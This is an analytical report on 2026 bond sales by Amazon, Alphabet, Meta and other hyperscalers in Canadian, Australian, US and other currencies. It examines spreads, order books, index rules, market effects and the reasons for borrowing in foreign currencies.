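Amazon paid 40 basis points over Canadian government bonds on the three-year tranche and 110 on the 30-year, Smith (2026) reported for Reuters in *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal*. The other three tranches were expected to pay between 40 and 80 basis points, according to Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*. The banks cut the spread on the longest bonds by only about five basis points during the sale, which saves Amazon about C$2.4 million a year.

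Amazon's spread was 70 basis points wider on its 30-year bonds than on its three-year bonds, whereas the spread on Alphabet's 32-year sterling bonds in February was only 15 basis points wider than on its three-year ones. Canadian pension funds and life insurers evidently competed less keenly for long corporate bonds than British ones did.

Amazon still paid less to borrow for 30 years in Canada (5%) than for three years in Britain (about 5.2%). Subtracting the spreads from the Canadian coupons gives government yields of roughly 3.0% for three years and 3.9% for 30 years. Amazon's three-year coupon in Canada was 1.8 points below its three-year yield in Britain, and lower government rates explain nearly all of that gap. As with the franc bonds, a company that wanted US dollars would have lost most of this advantage to the cost of swapping the currency.

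### Maple bonds and the index rule

A maple bond is a foreign borrower's bond in Canadian dollars. The borrower sells it to Canadian fund managers, insurers and pension funds, much as a Canadian company would. Rob Brown of the Canadian bank RBC, which worked on both sales, says in *Big Tech’s AI buildout is upending Canada’s bond market* (Balakrishnan, 2026) that foreign companies may have thought the market was too small for them as recently as three to five years ago. He says banks now show companies such as Amazon how much they could raise in Canada, Europe and the United States, and at what price.

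Maple bonds became easier to sell in early 2025 because the FTSE Canada Universe Bond Index began to include newly issued ones. Many Canadian funds measure their results against this index, and funds that simply copy it had no reason to buy maple bonds while it left them out.

A fund that holds 1% of every bond in the index now needs about C$140 million of Amazon's. The rule also affects managers who choose their own bonds. Before 2025, the index excluded maple bonds, so buying one meant departing from it. Now that Amazon's bonds are included, a manager who owns none will fall behind the index if those bonds do well. Giampiero D'Agnillo of iA Financial, a Canadian insurer and fund manager, told Balakrishnan that the change forces some investors to "do their homework" on the new names.

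The timing suggests that the index rule helped. Wealth Professional reports that the maple market was already booming before Alphabet entered it, and attributes the boom to the index change. By the time of Amazon's sale, foreign borrowers had sold at least C$33.8 billion of maple bonds in 2026, including about C$11.3 billion from borrowers other than Amazon and Alphabet. But the rule cannot be the only cause, since investors had several other reasons to buy.

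One reason was variety, D'Agnillo said, because Canadian banks and infrastructure companies had dominated the country's corporate bond market and investors had few ways to lend to technology companies. Money was also flowing into Canadian bond funds, whose managers had to invest it.

Amazon also timed its sale well. Canadian bond investors expected more than C$20 billion of coupon payments in the first half of June, according to a CIBC Capital Markets report cited in Transport Topics. In the same two weeks, the duration of the FTSE index was due to rise by about 0.165 years, an unusually large amount. Duration measures how strongly bond prices react to interest rates, and it is higher for longer bonds. An index's duration rises when short bonds mature and leave it, and funds that follow the index then buy longer bonds to match its duration. Amazon's ten-year and 30-year tranches, which made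 up 59% of its sale, suited these funds.

The index rule therefore helps explain why Canadian investors could buy so many bonds from foreign companies in 2026. The coupon payments and the change in duration help explain why Amazon could sell so many long bonds that week. It is impossible to tell from one sale how much Amazon would have raised under the old rule.

### What C$14 billion did to the market

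Companies sold C$84.5 billion of bonds in Canadian dollars in the first half of 2026, up from C$49.9 billion a year earlier, according to LSEG data cited by Balakrishnan. Amazon sold about 17% of the 2026 total, and Amazon and Alphabet together sold more than a quarter. Without them, sales would have grown by 24% instead of 69%.

Amazon raised about 13% as much in one day as companies raised in the domestic Canadian corporate bond market in all of 2025. Wealth Professional describes that year's C$33.8 billion of maple bonds as nearly a third of the market, which implies a total of slightly more than C$100 billion. The sale made Amazon one of the ten largest borrowers in the Canadian investment-grade corporate market, where it had never sold a bond before.

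Dhruv Mallick of the fund manager Leith Wheeler said that investors paid for the new bonds by selling other high-quality bonds, including long bonds from utilities and the bonds that Alphabet had issued in May. The sales of Alphabet's bonds suggest that some funds were replacing one hyperscaler's debt with another's rather than lending more to hyperscalers as a group.

Canada's bond market is small compared with the American one, but the sale had little effect on other companies' spreads there. They widened by as much as three basis points afterwards, according to Transport Topics. Wealth Professional reports that they widened by about two basis points on the Tuesday, to an average of 84.5, still more than 30% below the five-year average. Alphabet's franc sale in February was less than half as large in US dollars, yet it widened the spreads of A-rated companies in Switzerland by five to ten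 basis points.

Spreads may understate the disturbance, because government bonds moved too. If investors sell government bonds to buy Amazon's, government yields rise, and the spread between government and corporate yields can stay narrow while every borrower pays more. Etienne Bordeleau of Ninepoint Partners, a Canadian fund manager, said Canada's long government bonds did "massively" worse than comparable US ones on the day of the sale. He was not surprised, because the government usually auctions C$3 billion of 30-year bonds at a time and Amazon sold C$4.75 billion.

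The 30-year tranche carried about 55% of the interest-rate risk that investors took on in the whole sale. This was more than its share of the money raised, because long bonds lose far more value than short ones when yields rise. Long government bonds were the obvious thing for investors to sell in exchange for taking on that risk.

Chris Whelan of TD Securities, part of one of the banks that ran the sale, expected each new bond to "feel a bit heavier for the next month" and thought other companies would put off large sales for some time. Balakrishnan reported in July that some Canadian companies worried investors would have less room for their bonds after buying so many of Amazon's and Alphabet's. Investors also had reason to expect more bonds from the hyperscalers. Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that Amazon's return to the bond market pointed to AI investment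 in 2027 well above the $200 billion then planned for 2026.

On 19 November, Alphabet sold another C$6 billion of bonds in Canada in four tranches, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). The month before, it had reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter, when analysts had expected it to roughly break even. The new sale brought its Canadian borrowing to C$14.5 billion, slightly more than Amazon's, and the two companies' total to C$28.5 billion, more than a quarter of what all companies raised in the Canadian market in 2025. Canadian investors were clearly still willing to buy after Amazon's sale, though Alphabet waited five months after it and sold less than it had in May.

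### Alphabet in Australia

On 19 August 2026, Alphabet raised A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) in its first sale of Australian-dollar bonds, which traders call kangaroo bonds when the borrower is foreign. According to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, the sale was the largest ever by a company in the Australian market, and orders of about A$18 billion were also a record. The previous record for a sale was Apple's A$2.25 billion in 2015, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet raises A$5.5bn in Australia* (2026). Alphabet had planned to raise about A$5 billion but raised more because demand was strong.

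Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists six tranches.

| Due | Amount sold | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | A$500m | 5.20% |
| 2029 | A$750m | Floating |
| 2031 | A$750m | 5.50% |
| 2031 | A$1.5bn | Floating |
| 2036 | A$1bn | 6.25% |
| 2046 | A$1bn | 6.90% |

Alphabet's Australian bonds had an average term of 8.2 years, compared with 14.9 years for its Canadian bonds. Very long corporate bonds are new to Australia. The country's major banks and the French electricity company EDF sold 20-year bonds there only in the 12 months before Alphabet did, according to the fund manager Janus Henderson. Floating-rate bonds made up 41% of Alphabet's Australian sale, compared with 12% of Amazon's euro sale. They suit investors who expect interest rates to rise further, and the Reserve Bank of Australia had raised its rate three times in the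 first half of 2026.

Those rises also explain the high coupons. Alphabet pays 6.25% for ten years in Australian dollars, 1.9 percentage points more than it agreed to pay in Canadian dollars in May. Mitch Grosser of Commonwealth Bank says in the bank's *Australia's bond market pulls in the world, high rates and all* (2026) that foreign borrowers care more about the cost after they swap the money into their own currency than about the coupon, and that this cost had remained "relatively attractive".

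Alphabet may not have saved money by borrowing in Australian dollars. GlobalCapital's *Alphabet floods Kangaroo market with record A$5.5bn debut* reports that Alphabet paid a modest concession to its dollar curve, meaning somewhat more than its existing US dollar bonds implied. If that comparison leaves out the cross-currency basis, the swap into US dollars could have offset some of the extra cost, since Du and colleagues found that the basis in Australian dollars tended to favour foreign borrowers who want US dollars.

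Alphabet's sale was a smaller event for Australia than Amazon's was for Canada. Foreign borrowers had already sold about A$60 billion of kangaroo bonds by late July, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026), and Alphabet added about 9% to that. Borrowers sold A$191.7 billion of bonds through banks in the first half of the year. Alphabet's sale equals less than 3% of that total, but the total includes bonds from governments and banks, so Alphabet's share of ordinary companies' bonds must be much larger.

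Chamath De Silva of Betashares, an Australian fund manager, told Reuters that he expected Amazon to be the next to sell Australian-dollar bonds, but it does not appear to have sold any by early December. It is also unclear what Alphabet needs Australian dollars for. In March, Google paused a reported $20 billion plan for data centres in Australia because of a tax dispute, and The Next Web found no evidence linking the bonds to that project.

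## Dollar sales in 2026 and the weaker demand of July

Amazon borrowed mostly in US dollars in 2026. It raised $37 billion in March and $25 billion in July, together more than ten times what it later raised in pounds. The March sale drew one of the largest order books in corporate bond history. In July, investors placed half as many orders and wanted a bigger discount.

### The two sales

On 10 March, Amazon offered dollar bonds in 11 tranches, with maturities from two to 50 years. It had sought $25 billion to $30 billion, but orders reached about $126 billion, according to Transport Topics, and it sold $37 billion. Only three corporate bond sales in dollars had ever been larger, and all three funded acquisitions. The banks cut the spread on the 50-year bonds from about 155 basis points over US Treasury bonds to 130. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds*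 (2026) puts that day's bond sales by all companies at a record $66 billion, so Amazon accounted for more than half.

Amazon sold dollar bonds again on 7 July, in eight tranches, the longest due in 40 years. A Bank of America note called the sale a "surprise", according to Gerut's *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). The banks cut the spread on the 40-year bonds by 20 basis points, to about 125, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). Orders then fell by a third, to about $41 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

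The table adds Amazon's previous dollar sale, using TTNews, SiliconANGLE, Transport Topics and 9fin. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $15bn | $37bn | $25bn |
| Peak orders | about $80bn | about $126bn | about $62bn |
| Cover ratio at the peak | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Orders after the spread was final | about $40bn | – | about $41bn |
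| Final cover ratio | 2.7 | – | 1.6 |

Bank of America compared a ratio of orders to bonds sold of 2.5 in July with 3.2 in March. The March figure implies orders of about $118 billion, which is below the peak, so it may come from late in the sale, after some investors had dropped out. In that case it should be compared with July's final ratio of 1.6, which is half as high. Even Amazon's sterling sale in September ended with a higher ratio than the July sale.

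However, demand in July looks less weak when compared with November. Final orders were almost the same in both sales, even though investors had bought another $37 billion of bonds in between. The final ratio of orders to bonds sold was lower in July because Amazon sold $10 billion more.

### The discount and the trading afterwards

In July, Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points more yield on its longest new bonds than on its existing ones, Gerut reports. This extra yield, called a concession, has averaged about eight basis points for AI-related bond sales since the start of 2025, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

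Amazon probably gave a smaller concession in March than in July, even though some commentators already thought the March bonds were cheap. Bank of America judged the July sale the weakest new issue by any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025, and therefore weaker than Amazon's March sale.

The July sale also hurt investors who already owned hyperscalers' bonds, as spreads on those bonds widened by six to 15 basis points that day. For a 50-year bond yielding about 6%, a 15-basis-point widening lowers the price by about 2.4%. If spreads on Amazon's March bonds widened by close to 15 basis points, buyers of the longest ones lost almost two years' worth of their spread in a day. Treasury yields also rose, with the ten-year yield up eight basis points, and Bank of America thought Amazon's sale had contributed.

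The July bonds also seem to have weakened later. When Microsoft offered 40-year bonds in October, its banks first suggested a spread of up to 135 basis points. InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg, describes this as the level of comparable Amazon and Alphabet bonds. If this refers to where those bonds were trading, the spread on Amazon's 40-year bonds had widened by about ten basis points since July.

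Bank of America wrote of the July sale that "investors are pushing back," though it did not yet consider the resistance significant. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw a broader decline in demand. The cover ratio for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly five in February to below two in July, according to Fortune (2026), while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. This suggests that the weakness was specific to hyperscalers. But Slok published his figures about a week after Amazon's sale, so the July figure may reflect that sale alone.

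The timing was also poor. Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and SpaceX's bonds fell sharply once they began trading. Fund managers who lost money on them had reason to ask for higher yields from the next large technology borrower.

### How repeated borrowing raises a company's costs

Suppose a $10 billion bond fund may lend no more than 2% of its money, or $200 million, to any one company. It bought $50 million of Amazon's bonds in November and $110 million in March, so in July it has room for only $40 million. It cannot buy more than that, even at a wider spread. Amazon has to find other investors, who may not have wanted its bonds at the earlier spread.

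The fund could make room by selling its older Amazon bonds, but that would lower their price and raise their spread, which is the starting point for pricing new ones. Nobody will accept 125 basis points on a new bond if a nearly identical one pays 135. Oracle's spread similarly jumped by more than 75 basis points after it sold $18 billion of bonds in autumn 2025, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026). Doubts about Oracle's finances probably also contributed.

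Bond indexes support demand, because funds that follow them have to buy more of a company's debt as it borrows more. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* argues that AI companies' bonds have become almost unavoidable for this reason. It cites an MUFG estimate that AI-related industries made up 18% of the investment-grade corporate index at the end of 2025, second only to banks. This guarantees some demand for each new sale. But managers who already match the index's share of AI debt do not need to buy at a narrow spread, and may be uneasy about having so much money in one industry.

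AI-related debt makes up a larger share of new bonds than of existing ones, at least by some measures. Debt for advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve report that 樊 summarised. Barclays put AI-related debt at nearly 15% of all US investment-grade sales in June, a lower figure at least partly because the total includes banks' bonds. Scott Schulte of Barclays told Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss that the share was still very low relative to all the debt in the indexes. He was right that investors had room for more, but each company's share also matters, and Amazon was among the heaviest borrowers.

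Investors who expect another sale soon can also wait for it. In January, Dominique Toublan of Barclays asked how the market would react if hyperscalers "have to borrow $10bn every quarter". Amazon sold $77 billion of dollar bonds in less than eight months, more than twice that pace. If an investor buys a 40-year bond at a spread of 125 basis points and the next sale pushes the spread to 135, the price falls by about 1.5%, more than the 1.25% the investor earns from the spread in a year.

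Losses of this kind were common in 2026. By early November, investment-grade dollar bonds had returned only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries since January, according to Goldman Sachs, so investors had earned almost nothing extra for taking on companies' credit risk.

A company can reduce investors' incentive to wait for its next bond sale by promising not to sell more. People with knowledge of the July sale told Bloomberg that it completed Amazon's dollar borrowing for the year, and that any further dollar sales would be opportunistic. That qualification left Amazon free to sell more, so the promise had only limited value. About three weeks later, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion.

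### What ten basis points cost

A spread that is ten basis points wider costs $25 million a year on $25 billion of bonds, which Amazon can easily afford.

Adding to a bond sale can be expensive even when the average spread looks modest. Suppose Amazon can sell $20 billion of bonds at a spread of 100 basis points over Treasuries but needs to offer 110 to sell $25 billion. It would pay $200 million a year above Treasury yields on the smaller sale and $275 million on the larger one. The extra $5 billion therefore costs $75 million a year, equivalent to a spread of 150 basis points, because Amazon has to pay the wider spread on the first $20 billion too.

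If investors still want the extra ten basis points the next time Amazon sells $25 billion of bonds, its annual interest cost will rise by another $25 million. The fall in the price of its old bonds does not directly cost Amazon anything, because their coupons are fixed.

The general level of interest rates matters more for now. Amazon must repay $2 billion of 3.3% bonds in April 2027 and $1.25 billion of 1.2% bonds in June, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Replacing both with new bonds at 5.5% would cost it about $98 million more a year, almost four times the cost of ten basis points on the whole July sale.

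### Sales from August to December

Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds on 6 August, a month after Amazon's difficult sale. No large hyperscaler sold investment-grade bonds in dollars for the next 12 weeks, according to 张雅琦's *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市* (2026). Then Microsoft, Oracle and Meta raised $50 billion between 29 October and early November.

Including Alphabet's and Meta's euro bonds, the five sales that week raised $67 billion and brought the hyperscalers' total for 2026 to $296 billion, according to 凤凰网. That total exceeded Goldman Sachs's forecast for the whole year. The bank had also predicted that Microsoft would not need to borrow before January, which proved wrong within a day. Goldman Sachs thinks some companies were raising money early for 2027 because they feared that investors might later be less willing to lend.

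The table shows the three dollar sales. The coupons come from Moltzen, and Oracle's amount is the $50 billion minus the other two sales.

| Company | S&P rating | Amount sold | Cover ratio at the peak | Coupon on bonds due in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | $25bn | more than 4 | 6.15% |
| Oracle | BBB- | about $10bn | – | 8.65% |
| Meta | AA- | $15bn | 3.9 | 7.35% |

Microsoft's sale on 29 October was its first in dollars since 2017. It received orders for more than four times the bonds it sold (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*). The spreads were 45 basis points for five years, 65 for ten and 95 for 30 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). In 2017 Microsoft paid 85 basis points on its ten-year bonds. Investors therefore did not charge it more than before the AI boom, though corporate spreads in general are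 now below their long-term median.

The spreads on all three new bonds widened by two or three basis points the next day, a small loss, after results from Amazon and the chip maker Intel had unsettled investors. The spread on Microsoft's old bonds due in 2057 had widened more, by about 15 basis points during October to 74. The new 30-year bonds paid 21 basis points more than that. Part of the difference may be a concession to buyers, but the old bonds have a 4.5% coupon and trade at about $78 per $100 of face value, and bonds that trade so far below face value often have narrower spreads.

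Meta is a better test than Microsoft of whether investors were tired of repeated borrowing, because Microsoft had the highest possible rating and had not borrowed in this market for nine years. Meta had already sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in April, when orders reached $96 billion, or 3.8 times the amount sold. In November, orders peaked at $58 billion, or 3.9 times, according to 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债* (2026). By this ratio alone, demand had fully recovered.

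But Meta paid far more than in April. The spread on its 30-year bonds was 220 basis points even after a cut of 30, almost 90 more than in April, which adds about $9 million a year to the interest on every $1 billion borrowed. It also sold $10 billion less. The cover ratio was high because Meta's banks had offered enough to attract buyers, rather than because investors were as willing to lend as they had been in the spring.

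Investors also asked other AI companies for large concessions. In early November, the concession on AI-related dollar bonds averaged about 18 basis points, close to what Amazon had offered on its longest bonds in July. The average on other companies' bonds was less than seven basis points.

Every hyperscaler that tried to sell dollar bonds could still do so, but investors demanded much higher interest rates from some than from others. The three companies sold their 2046 bonds within about a week of each other, when Treasury yields were similar, so most of the 2.5-percentage-point gap between Microsoft's and Oracle's coupons reflects the difference in their credit risk.

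These sales all took place before 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 6.4% as investors feared that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centres. By the end of the month, bond buyers were paying more attention to whether data centres would be finished and what collateral they offered, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026). No hyperscaler appears to have sold dollar bonds between 5 November and early December.

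Amazon has apparently not sold any dollar bonds since July. Demand for them may have recovered, as it did for Meta's, but only at a wider spread, and investors have had five months to make room in their portfolios for more of Amazon's debt. Investors also expect a lot of new debt from the hyperscalers, since Goldman Sachs forecasts that the group will sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027.

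## Why the companies borrow in several currencies

Between February and late November 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold bonds worth almost $97 billion in eight foreign currencies. The table lists the sales in order. The Hong Kong and Singapore figures come from 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026), and the cover ratios for those two sales are minimums. The dollar sizes of Alphabet's sterling sale and its two sales in early May were converted at exchange rates from around that time. A dash marks a missing figure.

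| Date (2026) | Company | Currency | Size ($bn) | Tranches | Maturities (years) | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alphabet | Pound | 7.5 | 5 | 3 to 100 | 5.4 |
| February | Alphabet | Swiss franc | 4.0 | 5 | 3 to 25 | – |
| March | Amazon | Euro | 16.8 | 8 | 2 to 38 | about 1.9 |
| May | Alphabet | Euro | 10.5 | 6 | 4 to 37 | – |
| May | Alphabet | Canadian dollar | 6.1 | 4 | 5 to 30 | – |
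| May | Amazon | Swiss franc | 3.6 | 6 | 3 to 25 | – |
| May | Alphabet | Yen | 3.6 | 7 | 3 to 40 | – |
| June | Amazon | Canadian dollar | 10.0 | 5 | 3 to 30 | about 2 |
| August | Alphabet | Australian dollar | 3.9 | 6 | 3 to 20 | 3.3 |
| September | Amazon | Pound | 5.8 | 4 | 3 to 19 | 2.5 |
| November | Alphabet | Euro | 6.7 | 7 | 2 to 19 | 2.8 |
| November | Meta | Euro | 10.1 | 6 | 4 to 38 | 5.9 |
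| November | Alphabet | Hong Kong dollar | 2.0 | 3 | 2 to 10 | 2.0 |
| November | Alphabet | Singapore dollar | 1.8 | 4 | 2 to 30 | 1.8 |
| November | Alphabet | Canadian dollar | 4.2 | 4 | – | – |

Bank of America calculated that the foreign-currency share of hyperscalers' bond sales had doubled to 30% by the start of June, according to Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* (2026). Almost all of the earlier share came from Alphabet, whose two euro sales raised about $15 billion in 2025, when the group sold slightly less than $100 billion of bonds.

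The foreign-currency share has changed little since June. The hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds by early November, and Alphabet added about $8 billion later that month, so foreign currencies now account for roughly 32%. The share varies widely by company. Alphabet's 2026 bond sales had reached $45 billion in dollars and $35.8 billion in foreign currencies by the end of September, according to EconoTimes, so its foreign share was 44%. It then sold foreign-currency bonds four more times and apparently no dollar bonds, which raised the share to about 53%. Amazon's share is 37% and Meta's is 20%.

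Amazon's six bond sales in 2026 total about $98 billion. 信報財經新聞 and others reported $92 billion in September, which matches the total without the sterling bonds.

Many of the public explanations for these sales come from bankers whose firms earned fees on them. John Servidea of JP Morgan and Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas both work for banks that led sales for Amazon and Alphabet. They know more than most outsiders about what the companies wanted, but they have an interest in making foreign-currency bonds sound attractive to other companies. Amazon has said very little. It told Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss that it regularly reviews its operating plan and makes financing decisions based on those reviews, such as selling bonds in several currencies.

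### New buyers and relief for the dollar market

Bankers most often say that the companies need more investors than the dollar market can offer. Servidea told Reuters that borrowing abroad also lets the companies wait longer between dollar bond sales. Randy Vogel of Wilmington Trust, which invests in bonds, made a similar argument to Marketplace, saying that some investors limit how much they lend to any one company.

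Borrowing in a new currency brings new buyers because most bond investors prefer bonds in their own currency. In *International Currencies and Capital Allocation* (2020), Matteo Maggiori, Brent Neiman and Jesse Schreger studied mutual fund holdings around the world and found that investors mostly hold bonds in their home currency, even when the borrower is foreign. They also found that companies that borrow only in their own currency attract little money from abroad. The US dollar is a partial exception, since foreigners buy dollar bonds. But a Swiss pension fund that pays pensions in francs may buy Amazon's franc bonds without considering its dollar bonds.

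The timing of the sales supports Servidea's view. Between its dollar bond sales in February and August, Alphabet raised about $20 billion in euros, Canadian dollars and yen. It avoided the dollar market in the autumn, when Microsoft, Oracle and Meta were borrowing there. Amazon sold its sterling bonds two months after its difficult dollar sale in July, and it doesn't appear to have sold dollar bonds since.

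Borrowing abroad at a wider spread can still save a company money if it keeps down the spread on its dollar bonds. Suppose Amazon had sold all $98 billion of its 2026 bonds in dollars instead of $62 billion, and the larger supply had widened its average spread by ten basis points. On the full $98 billion, that would cost an extra $98 million a year. Amazon would therefore have been no worse off selling the other $36 billion abroad at a spread up to 27 basis points wider than on the $62 billion it sold in dollars. This may be why it sold bonds in Switzerland even though its spreads there were wider than in the United States. The ten basis points are an assumption, but investors wanted a concession of about twice that on Amazon's longest bonds in July.

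Some of the evidence fits less well. Meta sold no bonds abroad in the six months between its dollar sales in April and November. Alphabet first borrowed in euros in April 2025, when it had very little debt and could easily have sold more dollar bonds. Bankers told Bahceli that the companies wanted to diversify before they needed to. That is plausible, because a company can return more easily to a currency in which it has already sold bonds, but it is difficult to test.

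The number of new buyers is uncertain too. Large fund managers run funds in several currencies and may apply one limit to all of a company's bonds. Order books do not separate new investors from old ones, and some orders do not come from investors. The early orders of about $5 billion for Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds included bids from the banks arranging the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026).

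The smaller markets also have limits. In June, some Canadian investors sold Alphabet's bonds to make room for Amazon's. The search for new buyers better explains why a company would keep adding currencies, as Alphabet has, than why it would repeatedly sell bonds in the same one.

### Lower cost

Winnie Cisar of the research firm CreditSights told Marketplace that interest rates on corporate debt were in some cases more than 1.5 percentage points lower in Europe than in the United States. On Amazon's euro sale, a difference of 1.5 points would amount to about $250 million a year in interest. Duquerroy and colleagues also give lower borrowing costs as one reason for selling bonds abroad, citing a 2025 ECB study of reverse Yankees by Domenech Palacios, Jančoková and Tomov.

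Meta's dollar and euro bond sales in November are convenient to compare because they took place a day apart. Rijo notes that the dollar bonds have higher coupons than the euro bonds of similar maturity. Meta pays 7.35% on dollar bonds due in 2046 and 6.05% on euro bonds due in 2044, a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

Most of that difference comes from lower general interest rates in the euro area, and a currency swap would cancel it if Meta wanted dollars. A company that wants euros doesn't need to sell euro bonds to get the low rate, because it can sell dollar bonds and swap the money into euros at roughly the same rate.

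There is little evidence that the companies pay narrower spreads in foreign currencies. Meta paid 333 basis points over swap rates on its longest euro bonds and 220 over Treasuries on its 30-year dollar bonds. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because long Treasuries have yielded well above dollar swap rates in recent years, but they don't suggest a large saving in euros. Alphabet also paid slightly more in Australia than its existing dollar bonds implied. Servidea, who had a reason to advertise low costs, told Reuters only that foreign rates were lower than dollar rates in some cases, or at least similar.

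The choice of currencies is further evidence that low cost is not the main reason. Interest rates in pounds, Australian dollars and Hong Kong dollars were not low in 2026, yet Alphabet and Amazon raised about $19 billion in those currencies, a fifth of all the foreign-currency borrowing in the table.

Still, borrowers often respond to low interest rates. In *Foreign Currency-Denominated Borrowing in the Absence of Operating Incentives* (2007), Matthew McBrady and Michael Schill studied governments and public agencies that had no foreign income to match. These borrowers tended to choose currencies in which borrowing was cheaper, with or without the cost of hedging included. Companies have another reason to prefer low coupons, which reduce the interest expense in their accounts even if the currency later rises and makes the debt more expensive to repay.

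### Income and spending in the same currency

John Bai, a finance professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that it makes sense for a company with large euro revenues to borrow in euros, because it can repay the debt without converting money. Guy LeBas of the investment firm Janney Montgomery Scott called euro bonds an easy way to reduce the effect of exchange rates. Their views are useful because neither works for a bank known to have led these sales, but they were describing what large companies should do rather than what Amazon or Alphabet had told them.

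Simi Kedia and Abon Mozumdar found in *Foreign Currency-Denominated Debt* (2003) that large US companies tended to borrow in the currencies of countries where they did business.

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US regulator for the first quarter, classifies all €14.5 billion of the euro bonds as a net investment hedge, which means Amazon uses the debt to offset changes in the dollar value of its foreign businesses. For example, if Amazon owns European businesses with net assets of €14.5 billion and the euro falls from $1.15 to $1.05, the businesses lose $1.45 billion of their dollar value. The dollar value of the debt also falls by $1.45 billion, so the two changes cancel out. If the euro rises instead, the businesses and the debt both grow in dollar terms.

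The euro apparently rose slightly between the sale and the end of March, and Amazon recorded a loss of $85 million after tax on the bonds. The loss did not reduce its net income because Amazon puts such gains and losses in a separate part of shareholders' equity, where they stay until it sells or largely winds up the foreign businesses. The low euro coupons, however, reduce its reported interest expense immediately. This treatment makes euro debt more attractive to a company that cares about its published profit.

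The classification supports Baratta's statement that the companies were mainly keeping the money in the currency they raised rather than swapping it back into dollars. Swapping the whole euro debt into dollars would have removed the exposure that Amazon now uses as a hedge, so he is probably right that Amazon did not swap the debt. But the accounts do not show where Amazon spent the money. It could have sold all €14.5 billion for dollars on the day it received it, built data centres in Virginia, and still owed euros that offset the value of its European businesses. Baratta's claim that the cash itself stayed in euros is therefore unconfirmed.

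The filing predates Amazon's franc, Canadian-dollar and sterling sales. Amazon may have treated those bonds the same way, since it has businesses in all three countries, but it could have swapped some of the money.

### What Amazon earns and spends in Britain

Sales in Britain easily cover the interest on Amazon's sterling bonds. Amazon's annual report for 2024 lists British net sales of $37.9 billion, or about £30 billion at that year's average exchange rate. The interest is £236 million to £266 million a year, less than 1% of those sales.

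Sales overstate the money available to pay interest, because most of the revenue goes to suppliers, staff and delivery. Amazon does not publish its British operating profit in that report, but its International segment, which covers its shops outside North America, had an operating margin of about 2.7% in 2024. At the same margin, British sales would produce about £800 million of operating profit, roughly three times the interest. The actual profit is probably higher, because British sales include cloud services, which have much higher margins than shops.

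Amazon can also spend the pounds it borrows in Britain, where it announced in June 2025 that it would invest £40 billion over three years. The sterling bonds would pay for about four months of that investment at the average rate. The £40 billion includes part of an earlier plan to spend £8 billion on British data centres from 2024 to 2028. The bond sale raised more than half of that £8 billion, though Amazon has not promised to spend the money on the data centres.

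These figures show that Amazon could match its sterling debt with British income and spending. But it may not have needed to issue sterling bonds, because some of the £30 billion it takes in each year was already available to pay for British projects. The bonds matter more if Amazon's spending in Britain is rising faster than its cash flow there, as it is across the company.

Matching also does not predict which currencies Amazon chose. Amazon had $27.4 billion of sales in Japan in 2024, but it has apparently sold no yen bonds during the AI boom. It sold $3.6 billion of bonds in Swiss francs, although Switzerland is a far smaller market for it. Alphabet's weakest match may be Australia, where it raised $3.9 billion five months after Google paused a large data-centre plan.

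### Buyers for particular maturities

Some investors need bonds that mature decades from now, and the companies can sell bonds in the markets where those investors are. Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets cited Europe's long-term buyers as a reason for the euro bond sales. Duquerroy and colleagues found that hyperscalers' euro bonds have significantly longer maturities than those of other industries, and that demand from pension funds and insurers was strong.

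The companies adjusted their bond sales to local demand. The share due in 18 years or more ranged from 41% for Alphabet's sterling bonds to about 6% for its yen bonds.

It is less clear that the companies first borrowed abroad to find long-term lenders. American investors also buy very long bonds, including the 50-year ones that Amazon sold in March. Alphabet had found the most demand for long bonds in pounds, but Amazon then borrowed in that currency for no more than 19 years, perhaps because high gilt yields discouraged it from borrowing for longer. Amazon was therefore not using the sterling market mainly to find lenders for 30 or 50 years.

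A range of maturities also makes refinancing less risky. A company that has to repay $20 billion in one month must be able to borrow again that month or hold the cash in advance. Alphabet and Amazon can spread their repayments over many dates and markets, so a bad week for dollar bonds will matter less to them. They could get most of this benefit by selling dollar bonds with more maturities, but they would then depend on a single market whenever they refinanced.

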